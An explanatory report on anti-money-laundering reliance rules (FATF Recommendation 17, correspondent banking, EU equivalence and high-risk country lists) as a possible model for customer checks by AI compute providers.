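# Anti-money-laundering reliance on foreign customer checks as a model for cloud computing providers

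## Customer checks in banking and in cloud computing

Money laundering is the disguising of criminal proceeds as lawful income. Launderers usually need banks, so the law in most countries requires banks to identify their customers, monitor their accounts, and report suspicious activity to the government. Bankers call this "know your customer", or KYC. The legal term for the checks is customer due diligence. Under certain conditions, a bank may use checks that another regulated firm has already made on the same customer instead of making every check itself. This is called reliance.

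In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed bank-style customer checks for companies that rent out computing power, especially the chips used to train AI models. These compute providers can also buy capacity from one another, sometimes across a border. A provider with a bank's duties would therefore need to know, as banks do, whose customer checks it may use.

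### The Financial Action Task Force

National laws against money laundering resemble each other because most follow the same template, the 40 Recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). FATF is an intergovernmental body founded in 1989. It lists 38 member countries and territories, including the United States, China and Russia, whose membership it suspended in February 2023. FATF (2012) is the current edition of the Recommendations, adopted in February of that year and last amended in June 2026.

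The Recommendations are not a treaty. FATF's *Mandate of the Financial Action Task Force* (2019), which sets out the body's tasks and organs, creates no legal rights or obligations by its own terms. A legal commentary on the previous version, *Financial Action Task Force Mandate 2012-2020*, classes that version as formally non-binding too. A bank in Lyon is bound by French law, and FATF cannot fine it.

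Governments write the Recommendations into their own law anyway, mostly because of the consequences if they don't. Members commit to implement the Recommendations in full and to let other members review how well they have done so, and FATF publishes the results. Nine regional bodies apply the same standards and the same kind of review elsewhere, bringing more than 200 jurisdictions into the system (FATF, 2025). FATF can place a country with serious gaps on one of two public lists. The "grey list" holds countries that have promised to fix their deficiencies by an agreed date (FATF, 2026). The much shorter "black list" held Iran, North Korea and Myanmar after the changes of October 30, 2026, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

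A listing hurts a country because other countries attach consequences to it. In February 2026 British regulations defined a high-risk country as any country on either FATF list "as they have effect from time to time". AAT Comment's *Updated list of high-risk and other monitored jurisdictions as of February 2026* (2026) reproduces this wording. British firms had to make extra checks on anyone established in such a country, so a decision by FATF changed what a bank in London had to do without a vote in Parliament. The government only had to announce the change, as it did in HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026). The American approach is looser. The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) tells US institutions to consider FATF's position when they review their own policies.

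### The four elements of customer due diligence

Recommendation 10 sets out what a bank has to learn about a customer. Suppose a twelve-person company that writes software for reading X-rays asks a bank for an account. The founder owns 70 percent of the company, and a holding company owns the other 30 percent. One investor owns all of the holding company.

(a) *Identify the customer and verify its identity.* The bank records the company's name, legal form, registered address and directors. It then checks these details against a reliable source that the company does not control, such as an extract from the official company register. This lets the bank detect a company that doesn't exist, which it could not do from the customer's form alone.

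(b) *Identify the beneficial owner.* This is the natural person who ultimately owns or controls the customer. The bank has to identify the investor behind the holding company and take reasonable steps to confirm who that is. Countries define beneficial ownership differently. Under the FinCEN definition that Egan and Heim use, a beneficial owner is anyone who exercises substantial control over the company or who owns or controls at least 25 percent of it. Both the founder and the investor qualify. The investor would not qualify with a 20 percent stake, unless they controlled the company in some other way.

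(c) *Understand the purpose of the relationship.* The bank asks what the account is for. The company says it expects payments from hospitals and will pay salaries and a large cloud bill. The bank has only the customer's word for much of this, but the answers give it something to compare later behavior with.

(d) *Monitor the relationship.* The bank watches whether the account is used as the company said it would be. If the X-ray company starts receiving large sums from a metals trader abroad and passing them on the same afternoon, the bank has to ask why. If it suspects a crime, it has to report its suspicion to the authorities.

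A bank checks a customer's identity and ownership and the account's purpose mainly when the account opens, and this produces a file that one firm could give to another. Monitoring produces no finished file, because it continues for as long as the account is open and requires seeing the transactions. FATF's rule on reliance, Recommendation 17, follows this division by letting a bank rely on others for the opening checks but requiring it to do its own monitoring.

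### The market for rented computing power

Developers train the largest AI models on thousands or tens of thousands of specialized chips, which must be close together because they constantly exchange data. Such clusters are expensive to build and cheaper to run at scale, which is why many developers rent. They usually use infrastructure as a service (IaaS), renting processing, storage or networks and running their own software on them.

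Several businesses can stand between a chip and the person who uses it. One owns the chip. A data center operator supplies the building, electricity, cooling and network connection. A cloud provider sells access to the machines by the hour, and a reseller may buy some of that access in bulk and sell it on to customers. One company can fill several of these roles. The largest cloud companies, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, run their own data centers, sell access to outsiders and supply their parent companies' AI teams. In other cases each role belongs to a separate firm, perhaps in a separate country.

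Each firm in such a chain has a contract with its immediate neighbors. The chip owner knows which cloud provider pays it, and the cloud provider knows the reseller. But they may not know who the end customer is unless contracts or the law require the firms in between to pass that information on.

Governments became interested in customer checks for cloud computing through export controls. In October 2022, the United States restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Egan and Heim pointed out in 2023 that a Chinese company could still rent the same chips over the internet, and that nobody was formally required to notice. They did not want a blanket ban. An exported chip cannot be recalled, but a provider can cut off access to a rented one at any time and knows how many hours the customer has used. Renting is therefore easier to control than selling, provided that someone knows who the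 customer is.

Their second reason, unrelated to China, was that a list of the biggest renters of computing power is also a rough list of the companies that build the most capable models, since those models need so much of it. A government that wanted to apply safety rules above some level of computing power would need that list, and the provider is well placed to keep it.

### From bank customers to compute customers

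Egan, then at the Harvard Kennedy School, and Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, addressed their proposal to the US government. American cloud providers then had no obligation to verify their customers' identities before giving them access to advanced chips. Egan and Heim adapted the duties of a US bank for compute providers.

All four elements of Recommendation 10 have a counterpart in the proposal. If the X-ray company wanted a large cluster, the provider would collect its proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and list of directors. It would also collect the names, birth dates, nationalities and home addresses of the founder and the investor, and check what it could against government registers. It would ask in general terms what the computing power was for and, "where relevant", look into anyone the customer meant to sublet it to. Afterwards it would monitor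 usage, and would ask for an explanation if a customer that had said it would only run a finished model appeared to be training a new one. Providers would report customers that matched a government-defined high-risk profile, and one suggested warning sign is a home country on FATF's black list.

The authors expected identity checks to be easy, since a company with a bank account has already gathered most of the documents for its bank. They were less confident about checking a customer's purpose, because cloud companies promise their customers privacy and some offer services designed so that the provider cannot see the customer's data.

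The scheme is much narrower than banking in one respect. Banks check customers of every size, but Egan and Heim wanted full checks only for customers above a threshold. They expressed the threshold as a total number of arithmetic operations, because a provider can work that out from its bills. Suppose a chip can perform at most 10^15 operations a second, or 3.6 × 10^18 an hour. Then 10,000 such chips running for 1,000 hours can perform up to 3.6 × 10^25. The true figure will be lower, since chips rarely run at full speed, but the provider can calculate this upper limit without looking at the customer's files. Warnings would go off at, say, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold.

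Egan and Heim suggested an initial threshold equal to the computing power used to train the leading models of 2023, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. Only a handful of models would have reached it then. They also argued that hardly any customers would be near the threshold, because ordinary customers use far less computing power and the big developers far more, and orders worth tens of millions of dollars go through a sales team anyway. This was a judgment about the 2023 market rather than a measurement, and part of it would soon be out of date. By their own figures, the computing power needed for training was doubling every six to twelve months. At that rate it grows by a factor of 8 to 64 over three years, so an unchanged threshold would catch many more customers by late 2026. They expected this and asked for regular reviews. They left out the computing power used to run finished models for users.

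Egan and Heim saw the history of banking partly as a warning. The US Bank Secrecy Act required banks to report certain transactions, but for its first decade or so regulators did not enforce this and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, reporting rose sharply, and so did evasion. Customers who knew that banks reported transactions above $10,000 in a day split their money into smaller amounts, a practice called structuring. A developer could similarly split a project among several cloud providers, each of which would see only a modest customer. Egan and Heim proposed that providers share information, though they conceded that US antitrust law might hinder this.

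The proposal also called for other countries to join, and suggested an intergovernmental organization for computing power, modeled on FATF, to help governments share information about risks and align their standards. FATF had been operating for three decades by then, and the proposal described its counterpart for computing power in only one paragraph.

### The provider as intermediary

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, gave the compute provider a larger role. They compared it to an airline, which enforces rules made by others by verifying passengers' identities, keeping records on them and refusing boarding in certain cases. A compute provider could act as a similar intermediary between governments and AI developers.

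Heim and colleagues saw four functions for the cloud provider. As a securer, the provider protects the customer's model and data from theft. As a record keeper, it stores basic facts about who used how much computing power, so that investigators can trace an incident afterwards. As a verifier, it checks who the customer is and, within limits, what sort of work the customer's machines are doing. As an enforcer, it restricts or cuts off a customer that breaks the rules. Customer due diligence in banking falls mostly under record keeping and verification. Cutting off a customer is a heavier responsibility, and it is awkward when the customer is also the provider's business partner. Heim and colleagues acknowledged that many leading AI companies had close ties to the big cloud companies, and insisted that a firm should not escape the rules by calling its use internal.

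They thought the burden would be lighter than in finance, because far fewer firms can supply computing power on this scale than can open a bank account. Their main example was President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which called for providers to run a customer identification program for foreign customers. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the American scheme in their paper is out of date. Both papers show where the idea came from but are not guides to the law of 2026.

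Heim and colleagues noted that the scheme would depend on many countries adopting it, since developers could otherwise move their work to wherever the rules were weakest. They acknowledged that they had not explored the international side in detail, especially its legal aspects, which is where a chain of providers causes problems.

### Two providers and one customer

The X-ray company, customer C, rents 4,000 chips from provider B, whose business is in one country. B owns 3,000 of the chips, and C trains its model on those. B rents the other 1,000 from provider A in another country, and C uses them to test finished versions of the model.

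B has done everything a careful bank would do. It has the register extract, knows about the founder and the investor, has asked what the chips are for, and monitors how C uses them. A has a contract only with B, so it records B as its customer, even though the work running on those 1,000 chips is C's.

Now suppose that the law in A's country requires A to know who uses its chips. May A rely on B's check of C? A could instead check C itself, but C would then have to hand over the same documents twice, and B would have to reveal a good customer to a firm that might want to win that customer for itself. A could check only B, which would be cheap, but then anyone A would have turned away could come in through B. If A asks for the results of B's check and treats them as its own, it needs some reason to trust the work of a firm that answers to a different government and perhaps has no legal duty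 to check anyone.

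## What reliance on another firm's checks means

Banks faced provider A's problem long before cloud companies did, and FATF addressed it in Recommendation 17. Suppose the X-ray company has always banked in Toronto and now wants an account in London, so that British hospitals can pay it there. The Toronto bank has the register extract, knows about the founder and the investor behind the holding company, and knows roughly how the business makes money. The London bank could gather all of this again, or it could use the Toronto bank's findings in place of its own check, which is called reliance. The London bank would then be the relying firm and the Toronto bank the relied-upon firm.

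FATF lets countries permit reliance but doesn't require them to, so a country could forbid it and still comply. The Toronto bank doesn't have to cooperate either, since the Recommendation gives no bank a right to another bank's files.

*Recommendation 17*, a page from CFATF, the Caribbean body in FATF's regional network, gives the rule and FATF's official explanation of it, called an interpretive note. A bank may rely on others only for elements (a) to (c) of customer due diligence: the customer's identity, its beneficial owner, and the purpose of the relationship. The relying bank keeps "ultimate responsibility" for all three, so if the Toronto bank got the investor's name wrong, the London bank is responsible for the mistake.

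Element (c) fits awkwardly with reliance. A company's directors are the same people in both cities, but its London account has a different purpose from its Toronto one. The Toronto bank's file records why the company opened the Toronto account, so either the London bank or the Toronto bank, on its next call with the customer, still has to ask what the London account is for.

### The four conditions

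The London bank has to obtain the necessary information "immediately". This information consists of the check's findings, such as the company's registered details, its directors, the names of the founder and the investor, and the expected use of the account. FATF does not define "immediately" in hours, but national rules suggest that the relying bank must receive the findings as soon as the check is done, without having to ask for them. Hong Kong's anti-money-laundering ordinance requires a bank to get the information immediately after the other firm has carried out the check, but does not require copies of the documents at the same time. Notice 626 from Singapore's central bank also requires banks to obtain the information immediately.

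The London bank needs the investor's name to check it against a sanctions list and to decide whether the company is a high-risk customer. A letter from the Toronto bank saying that the company passed its checks would therefore not be enough, however reputable the Toronto bank is.

The London bank doesn't need a copy of the investor's passport on the day the account opens, but it must take adequate steps to satisfy itself that the Toronto bank would send one on request "without delay". The obvious step is a contract, which the London bank could test by requesting a few files. FATF's glossary defines "without delay" in hours, but for a different purpose, which is freezing the assets of people on United Nations sanctions lists. Countries have set their own limits for customer documents. British regulations require arrangements under which copies arrive immediately on request. The EU's new anti-money-laundering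 regulation, which applies from July 2027, allows up to five working days.

Even if both banks are willing, secrecy law can prevent them from meeting this condition. The relied-upon bank cannot lawfully keep its promise to send customer documents if its country's law forbids sending them abroad. Under FATF's Recommendation 9, financial secrecy laws should not hinder the other Recommendations, and FATF's assessors look specifically at whether banks can share the information that reliance requires.

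FATF requires the London bank to satisfy itself that the Toronto bank is "regulated, supervised or monitored" for customer due diligence and record-keeping, and that it has measures in place to comply. A public register will usually show whether a firm has a supervisor, but not whether its compliance department is any good. FATF doesn't prescribe how a bank should find that out. A bank might send a questionnaire, read the supervisor's published penalties, or look at a sample of files.

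This condition also limits who can be relied upon. The interpretive note restricts the term "third parties" to financial institutions and designated non-financial businesses and professions (DNFBPs), which is FATF's name for casinos, estate agents, dealers in precious metals and stones, lawyers, notaries, accountants, and firms that set up companies and trusts. These businesses handle transactions that are useful to launderers, and FATF wants countries to make them check their customers. A firm can therefore rely on a supervised notary but not on a telephone company, however carefully the company examines passports, because it has no anti-money-laundering duties to supervise.

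FATF has extended such duties to more businesses. In October 2018 it amended its standards to cover firms that exchange or hold virtual assets such as bitcoin, and in June 2019 it added a note on how the standards apply to them. Other businesses could rely on these firms' checks under Recommendation 17 only after the firms had such duties.

The last condition, country risk, applies to governments. When a government decides in which countries a relied-upon firm may be based, it should "have regard to" the information available on the level of risk there. The wording is weak, and FATF does not say that countries on its grey list are unacceptable or that all others are acceptable. The British government could accept Canadian banks and refuse those of some other country, and another government could decide differently. The EU, for example, has its own conditions for firms outside the Union.

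### Introducers and the 2003 rule

Reliance began as a commercial habit. A private bank, lawyer or financial adviser would introduce a client to another bank, which would accept the client partly because of the introduction. The Recommendation still uses old-fashioned wording for this, allowing banks to rely on third parties "to introduce business".

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, in which central banks and bank supervisors agree on common standards, warned in its 2001 paper *Customer Due Diligence for Banks* that banks risked relying too heavily on checks they merely expected an introducer to have made. It accepted introductions only if the introducer's checks were as rigorous as the bank's own would have been, the bank could verify them at any stage, and the introducer immediately handed over all the identification documents.

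FATF made this a general rule in Recommendation 9 of its 2003 text, but relaxed it. The bank still had to get the information immediately, but the introducer could keep the documents until the bank asked for them. This made reliance much more convenient, because two banks no longer had to keep a full set of the same papers, but it also left the relying bank dependent on the other firm for years afterwards.

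The 2012 revision renumbered the rule and kept most of it. The 2003 text already contained elements (a) to (c) and the requirements for immediate information and for copies on request. The main changes concerned four points.

- In 2003 the relied-upon firm had to be "regulated and supervised". The current wording adds "monitored" as an alternative, which suits professions such as law, where a bar association may do the overseeing.
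- The 2003 text told governments to consider which countries failed to apply the FATF Recommendations adequately. The current one speaks of the level of country risk, which can include corruption or conflict as well as bad law.
- FATF added a paragraph on reliance inside a corporate group.
- The interpretive note had excluded outsourcing and agency in a single sentence. FATF kept the exclusion and added an explanation of how to tell them from reliance.

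The 2012 wording of Recommendation 17 appears to be unchanged. FATF's published list of amendments runs from 2013 to February 2025 and includes none to that recommendation. The most recent update, in June 2026, was to Recommendation 6 and concerned sanctions that obstruct humanitarian aid (FATF, 2026).

### The paid vendor

Many banks pay a technology company to identify customers. The customer photographs their passport and their face, and the company's software compares the two and looks for signs of forgery. Recommendation 17 treats this as outsourcing rather than reliance, even though the bank is using another firm's check.

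The interpretive note distinguishes a relied-upon firm from a contractor by whose procedures it follows and who controls its work. A relied-upon firm applies its own procedures and usually has a relationship with the customer that is independent of the relying bank. The Toronto bank, for example, checked the X-ray company years ago for its own reasons. A contractor checks the customer on the bank's behalf, following the bank's procedures and under the bank's control. It normally meets the customer only because the bank sent them there.

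The London bank is responsible for a bad check whether it outsources the work or relies on the Toronto bank, but it has a different reason to trust the result in each case. It can trust a contractor because it sets the contractor's procedures, inspects the work and can end the contract. It has no such control over the Toronto bank, but it knows that a Canadian supervisor oversees that bank and can punish it. This is why Recommendation 17 requires a relied-upon firm to be supervised, while an outsourcing vendor can be a software company with no financial supervisor.

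Some vendors offer customers a reusable digital identity, which is checked once and then accepted by many businesses. Such a vendor has its own relationship with the customer and follows its own procedures, so it resembles a relied-upon firm much more closely than other vendors do. But it doesn't qualify as a relied-upon firm unless it also has anti-money-laundering duties and a supervisor. Otherwise, the bank may be able to use the digital identity as evidence in its own check, as it would a passport, but it cannot substitute the vendor's check for its own.

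### The foreign private bank

A private bank in Geneva has looked after a family's money for twenty years. The daughter is moving to London and wants a mortgage, so the Geneva bank introduces her to a London bank. The Geneva bank passes on her identity details, the source of her income and the purpose of the loan, and promises to send copies of the documents if the London bank asks.

This is reliance in its original form. The private bank has long known her independently, it used its own procedures, and a Swiss supervisor oversees it. The London bank must still meet the conditions for reliance: it must get the information now, the private bank must promise to supply documents and be allowed to do so under Swiss law, and a British rule must permit reliance on Swiss firms.

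Small changes in the facts would mean that this was no longer reliance. If the private bank only recommends the client and the London bank makes every check itself, the private bank has made an introduction. If the introducer is an unsupervised wealth adviser, the London bank may accept the client but must make its own checks. In either case, the introducer may know the family very well, and that knowledge may be useful to the London bank, but the London bank must still do all the checks itself.

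### The overseas subsidiary

Now suppose the London bank owns a subsidiary in Singapore, and one of the subsidiary's clients opens an account with the parent. The parent wants to use the subsidiary's check of that client. This is also reliance, because the subsidiary is a separate regulated company.

FATF makes reliance easier within a corporate group, because a parent can influence its subsidiary's standards. The whole group must apply FATF's rules on customer due diligence and record-keeping and a common anti-money-laundering program, and a public authority must supervise that program at group level. The authorities may then treat the program as satisfying the conditions that documents will be available and that the relied-upon firm is supervised and compliant. They may also drop the condition on country risk if the group's policies adequately reduce any higher country risk. The parent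 must still obtain the customer information immediately.

The authorities, not the group, make these decisions. Under the interpretive note, the home authority should be involved in judging controls across the group, and the host authorities in judging branches and subsidiaries. A parent company therefore cannot exempt itself, however good its compliance manual is. FATF clarified in October 2021 that its definition of a financial group is not limited to the banks, insurers and securities firms covered by the main international supervisory principles.

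A subsidiary's dealings with its parent can be group reliance, outsourcing or correspondent banking, depending on what the firms are doing for each other in a given arrangement. If the Singapore company also runs a processing center that checks new London customers under the London bank's procedures, that work is outsourcing. If it holds an account with its parent and sends its clients' payments through that account, the parent is acting as its correspondent bank. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks that writes guidance on financial crime, applies its correspondent banking principles to branches, subsidiaries and affiliates too. One subsidiary can be in all three positions at once, and a cloud reseller could likewise fall into more than one category.

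### The respondent bank

A coffee exporter in Nairobi sells to American roasters and wants payment in dollars. The exporter's bank has no branch in the United States, so it receives the money through a dollar account it holds at a bank in New York. This is correspondent banking. Better Regulation's *Annex 2 Correspondent banking* (2020), a copy of Basel Committee guidance, defines it in FATF's words as the provision of banking services by one bank to another. The New York bank is the correspondent and the Nairobi bank is the respondent. The relationship is continuing and repetitive, so a single transaction for another bank doesn't count. An arrangement only to exchange messages doesn't count either.

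The New York bank handles the exporter's money but knows little about the exporter, while the Nairobi bank has made a full check. The New York bank relies on the Nairobi bank in the everyday sense, but not in FATF's. In FATF's sense, reliance replaces a check that the relying firm would otherwise have to make, and the New York bank has no duty to check the exporter because its customer is the Nairobi bank. The Wolfsberg Group describes the correspondent (here the New York bank) as in effect the agent or conduit of the respondent (the Nairobi bank).

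The New York bank must check the Nairobi bank, and Recommendation 13 requires it to do more than it would for an ordinary company. On top of normal customer due diligence, it must understand the Nairobi bank's business, look into its reputation and the quality of its supervision, and assess its anti-money-laundering controls. The two banks must be clear about who is responsible for what, and senior management must approve the relationship. FATF's *Guidance on Correspondent Banking* confirms that these extra measures apply when the relationship crosses a border.

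For some years many banks suspected that supervisors wanted more than this, and that they might have to know their customers' customers, of whom a single respondent can have hundreds of thousands. To avoid that work, or simply the risk of a large fine, correspondents closed accounts for whole regions or classes of customers, which regulators call "de-risking". FATF began to clarify its position in June 2015 and issued full guidance in October 2016. FSB (2016), a notice from the Financial Stability Board, reported that under this guidance correspondents need not carry out due diligence on each of their respondents' customers. The guidance also treated de-risking as contrary to the Recommendations, since customers who lose their banks may move to less transparent channels.

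The New York bank must still monitor the payments that pass through the account, including the exporter's. If one looks strange, it asks the Nairobi bank about that payment and the customer behind it. If the answers are poor, it can refuse the payment or, eventually, close the account. It therefore learns about a few end customers, and only after a payment has looked strange, whereas a relying bank has the essential facts about every customer from the beginning.

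A variant called a payable-through account comes closer to reliance. The respondent's customers can use the correspondent account directly, for example by writing checks on it. Recommendation 13 requires the New York bank to be satisfied that the Nairobi bank has checked the customers who have direct access and can supply the information on request. Both requirements are also among the conditions of Recommendation 17, in slightly different words. But the New York bank doesn't have to obtain each customer's details at the start, and FATF deals with the arrangement under the correspondent rule.

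The 2003 interpretive note said explicitly that dealings between financial institutions on behalf of their clients fell outside the reliance rule. FATF left this sentence out in 2012. The omission seems to have made no difference, given Recommendation 13 and the later guidance, but someone who reads only Recommendation 17 could now miss the distinction.

### Relying on a firm that relied on another

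Suppose the Toronto bank never checked the X-ray company itself but relied on a bank in Dublin, where the founder had first set up the business. May the London bank rely on the Toronto bank?

Recommendation 17 contains no express answer. Its interpretive note describes the relied-upon firm as one that applies its own procedures "to perform the CDD measures", and the Toronto bank didn't perform them. But the bank did everything its own law required, and a lenient reader could say its file is as good as any other.

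This becomes a problem when the London bank asks for the investor's passport, because the Toronto bank has to get it from the Dublin bank. FATF requires banks to keep such records for at least five years after a relationship ends. If the company closed its Dublin account six years ago, the Dublin bank may have properly destroyed the file, and then nobody in the chain can show what the original check consisted of. The London bank also looked only at the Toronto bank's supervisor and controls and never considered Ireland, even though the Dublin bank did the original check.

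British guidance prohibits the practice. The Joint Money Laundering Steering Group, an industry body whose guidance the Treasury approves, tells firms to rely on another firm's verification only if that firm carried it out itself. The London bank would have to rely on the Dublin bank directly, if it could meet the conditions for doing so, or check the company itself.

The American rule achieves a similar result through a contract. A bank may rely on another financial institution for parts of its customer identification program only if a federal regulator oversees that institution. The other institution must promise in the contract that it or its agent will carry out the required procedures. Allowing an agent to do the work makes sense because the agent follows the institution's instructions and the check remains the institution's own. If the Toronto bank had hired a vendor to examine the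 investor's passport, there would still be only one step of reliance. It is harder to read the contractual promise as covering a check that a third institution had already made for its own purposes.

Chains of institutions are more acceptable in correspondent banking than in reliance. A respondent may let smaller banks send payments through its account, which is called nesting, and the correspondent is supposed to find out about this and judge the risk. Chains are more acceptable here because the correspondent never claimed to have checked the customers at the far end, whereas a relying bank does make that claim and must be able to prove it.

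### Why monitoring stays with the relying firm

FATF leaves element (d), ongoing monitoring, out of Recommendation 17 without giving a reason there. Some countries explicitly prohibit reliance for this element. For example, Singapore's Notice 626 bars banks from relying on a third party to monitor their business relations with customers.

The simplest explanation is that only the London bank sees the transactions in the London account. The Toronto bank could monitor them only if the London bank sent it a constant feed of data and told it what to look for. That would be outsourcing, because the Toronto bank would be working on the London bank's instructions.

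Banks must also report suspicions about customers, but they generally must not reveal that they have done so, in case the customer finds out. The Toronto bank might have reported the X-ray company last month and be unable to disclose it, so the London bank could not infer from its silence that there was no report. Members of the same corporate group have somewhat more freedom to share information. In November 2017 FATF clarified what group members should share about unusual transactions, and how this fits with the ban on tipping off customers.

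Monitoring also includes keeping the file up to date, and the omission can leave the London bank with outdated information. Suppose the investor sells the holding company, which owns 30 percent of the X-ray company, to someone on a sanctions list. The Toronto bank learns of the sale at its next annual review and acts on it. Recommendation 17 expects the London bank to obtain the information at the start and to make sure it can get documents on request, but it doesn't require the Toronto bank to report changes. Unless the two banks have agreed to do more than FATF requires, the London bank's file will still name the old investor until the London bank asks for an update.

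## When foreign rules and supervision count as equivalent

FATF lets each government decide which countries a relied-upon firm may be based in. Under the European Union's own test, in place since 2005, another country's rules and supervision must be "equivalent", meaning good enough for European firms to use customer checks made under them.

Suppose the X-ray company now wants an account in Paris, and the Paris bank would like to use the Toronto bank's check. Canada is a "third country", the EU's term for any country outside the Union. French law cannot bind the Toronto bank, so someone has to judge whether Canadian law requires much the same of it as French law requires of banks in France.

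### The shared list of equivalent countries

The test first appeared in the Third Money Laundering Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2005/60/EC* (2005). A directive binds governments, which then write it into their own law. Each member state could choose whether to permit reliance. If it did, the foreign firm had to be a type of business the directive covered, such as a bank, notary or accountant, and its country's law had to require professional registration. The country also had to impose requirements equivalent to the directive's. This last condition concerned the country's law much more than the firm's conduct, so a bank in Toronto could meet it even if the bank checked its customers carelessly.

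The directive presumed that one EU member state's checks were as good as another's. A country that let its firms rely on domestic banks also had to let them rely on banks in other member states, even if those banks had examined different documents than its own law required.

The directive did not define "equivalent". Mondaq's *Getting out of Europe* traced the word to this directive and found that the British regulations implementing it did not define the word either. It also explained that equivalence was a response to critics who had called the directive an expensive trade barrier, because it gave firms outside the Union a way to keep doing business with firms inside it.

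Member states had to inform each other and the European Commission, the EU's executive, when they considered a country equivalent. If the Commission found that a country fell short, all member states had to prohibit reliance on firms there, but the Commission had no power to declare a country equivalent for all of them.

This could have produced 27 different answers about Canada, so the member states agreed on a common list in a committee of national officials. The first version, from 2008, named Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Hong Kong, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, Russia, Singapore, South Africa, Switzerland and the United States. The list was not legally binding. The Paris bank was meant to presume that Canadian checks were acceptable unless it had evidence to the contrary.

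Under the directive, a bank could also skip most checks on a customer that was itself a bank in an equivalent country, so offshore financial centers cared a good deal about who was on the list. Mondaq reported that some offshore lawyers and STEP, an association of trust and estate practitioners, attacked the list vigorously, while the Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against tax havens, called it appropriate.

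The British Treasury published the list on May 12, 2008, but expected firms to build their own models of country risk rather than treat the list as definitive. According to Money Laundering Bulletin's *Dynamic uncertainty*, the Treasury probably anticipated "snorts of derision" from the firms' money laundering reporting officers. In the article's view, firms would have to keep discussing equivalence because a country's risk changes with its government's will to fight money laundering.

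### From equivalent countries to high-risk ones

The Fourth Directive of 2015, which member states had to apply from June 2017, ended positive listing, in which the EU named countries where firms could expect equivalent rules and supervision. A relied-upon firm outside the Union still had to make checks and keep records consistent with the directive, and be supervised consistently with it. The Commission now had to name countries with serious deficiencies instead, and member states had to prohibit reliance on firms established there.

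When the Commission proposed the change in 2013, it said that exempting a whole class of customers because of where they were based no longer fitted the risk-based approach that EU law was moving toward. Under that approach, a bank adjusts its checks to what it knows about each customer.

A list of high-risk countries is also easier to defend than a list of equivalent ones. To call Canada equivalent, officials have to vouch for its whole system, including the daily work of its supervisors, whereas they can call a country high-risk after finding one sufficiently serious defect. FATF was already publishing lists of countries with defects, but it had no list of countries whose firms others could safely rely on.

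The Commission's first list, in July 2016, followed FATF's, according to the timeline in the European Commission's *What the EU is doing and why*. In June 2018 the Commission adopted a method that kept the FATF lists as a baseline and added countries based on its own assessments. EUbusiness reports the argument for going further than FATF, which is that extra vigilance toward FATF-listed countries alone would not sufficiently protect the EU's financial system.

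In February 2019 the Commission used its new method to list 23 countries and territories, including Saudi Arabia, Panama and four US territories. The member states' governments, meeting in the Council, unanimously rejected the list the following month. They objected that the process had not been transparent and had not respected the affected countries' "right to be heard" (quoted in europa.ba, 2019). The Commission published a revised method in May 2020.

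The disputes continued in April 2024, when the European Parliament blocked a revision of the EU list that would have removed the United Arab Emirates, among others, although FATF had already taken the country off its grey list. The EU removed the Emirates in 2025.

Official assessments of a country can change greatly, as they did for Russia. EU member states listed it as an equivalent country in 2008. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not put the country on its grey or black list, so a bank that followed only those lists would have found no warning. The Commission added Russia to the EU's high-risk list in December 2025.

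In *Answer given by Ms McGuinness on behalf of the European Commission*, McGuinness told the European Parliament that listing a country was not a sanction, because its main consequence was that European firms had to carry out enhanced checks. That description is fair for most transactions, but the consequence is more severe for a bank that had hoped to use another bank's file, because it usually has to carry out the whole check itself.

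### What Article 48 requires

From July 10, 2027, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) will replace the national reliance rules and, unlike a directive, bind firms directly. Article 48(1) lets a firm with anti-money-laundering duties (an "obliged entity") rely on another such firm, inside or outside the Union, for the same opening checks as Recommendation 17, and likewise leaves ultimate responsibility with the relying firm. The relying firm must itself check whether the customer is under sanctions, because reliance does not cover that separate duty.

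Under Article 48(1)(a), the relied-upon firm must apply the regulation's requirements on customer due diligence and record-keeping, or equivalent ones if it is in a third country. The Paris bank therefore has to consider both Canadian law and whether the Toronto bank follows it. The due diligence requirements include ongoing monitoring, so the Toronto bank must monitor its own customers even though the Paris bank cannot rely on it for ongoing monitoring.

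The regulation does not define "equivalent", and small differences between laws can matter. Suppose four founders each own exactly 25 percent of a company. Under Article 52 all four are beneficial owners, because the EU threshold is "25 % or more". British law sets the threshold at more than 25 percent, so a London bank that followed it correctly might record none of them as an owner on the basis of their shares. The EU's own threshold in 2005 was 25 percent plus one share. A Paris bank that accepted the London bank's file without asking for the four names would not have met its own obligations, though it would be odd to conclude that every British check is unusable.

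Article 48(1)(b) requires that the relied-upon firm's compliance be supervised in a manner consistent with Chapter IV of the companion directive, (EU) 2024/1640. That chapter covers matters such as supervisors' powers, their risk ratings of firms, cooperation between home and host supervisors, and penalties for breaches. A country that copied the EU's customer rules would still fail this condition if its supervisor did not inspect firms.

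Article 48(2) also requires a firm that relies on a firm in a third country to take into account the geographical risk factors in the regulation's Annexes II and III, along with relevant information or guidance from the Commission, the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) or other authorities. Annex II lists signs of lower risk, such as an effective anti-money-laundering system. Annex III lists signs of higher risk, including widespread corruption and secrecy laws. None of these factors automatically rules a country in or out.

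### Firms in listed countries

Article 48(4) automatically bars an obliged entity from relying on a firm established in any third country that the Commission has identified under one of the three categories in Articles 29 to 31.

- Article 29 covers "high-risk third countries". These have significant strategic deficiencies that persist and that nobody is taking measures to mitigate. The Commission has to take account of calls by bodies such as FATF for countermeasures.
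- Article 30 covers countries with "compliance weaknesses". Here the Commission starts from the countries under increased monitoring, which in FATF's case means the grey list.
- Article 31 is for exceptional cases in which a country poses a specific and serious threat to the EU's financial system that the other two articles cannot deal with. The Commission can use it for a country that FATF has not listed.

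Only the first category is legally called "high-risk", but Article 48(4) also prohibits reliance on firms in countries with compliance weaknesses. A compliance officer who looked up only the term "high-risk" might miss this. The rule is considerably stricter than FATF's, which doesn't forbid reliance on firms in grey-listed countries.

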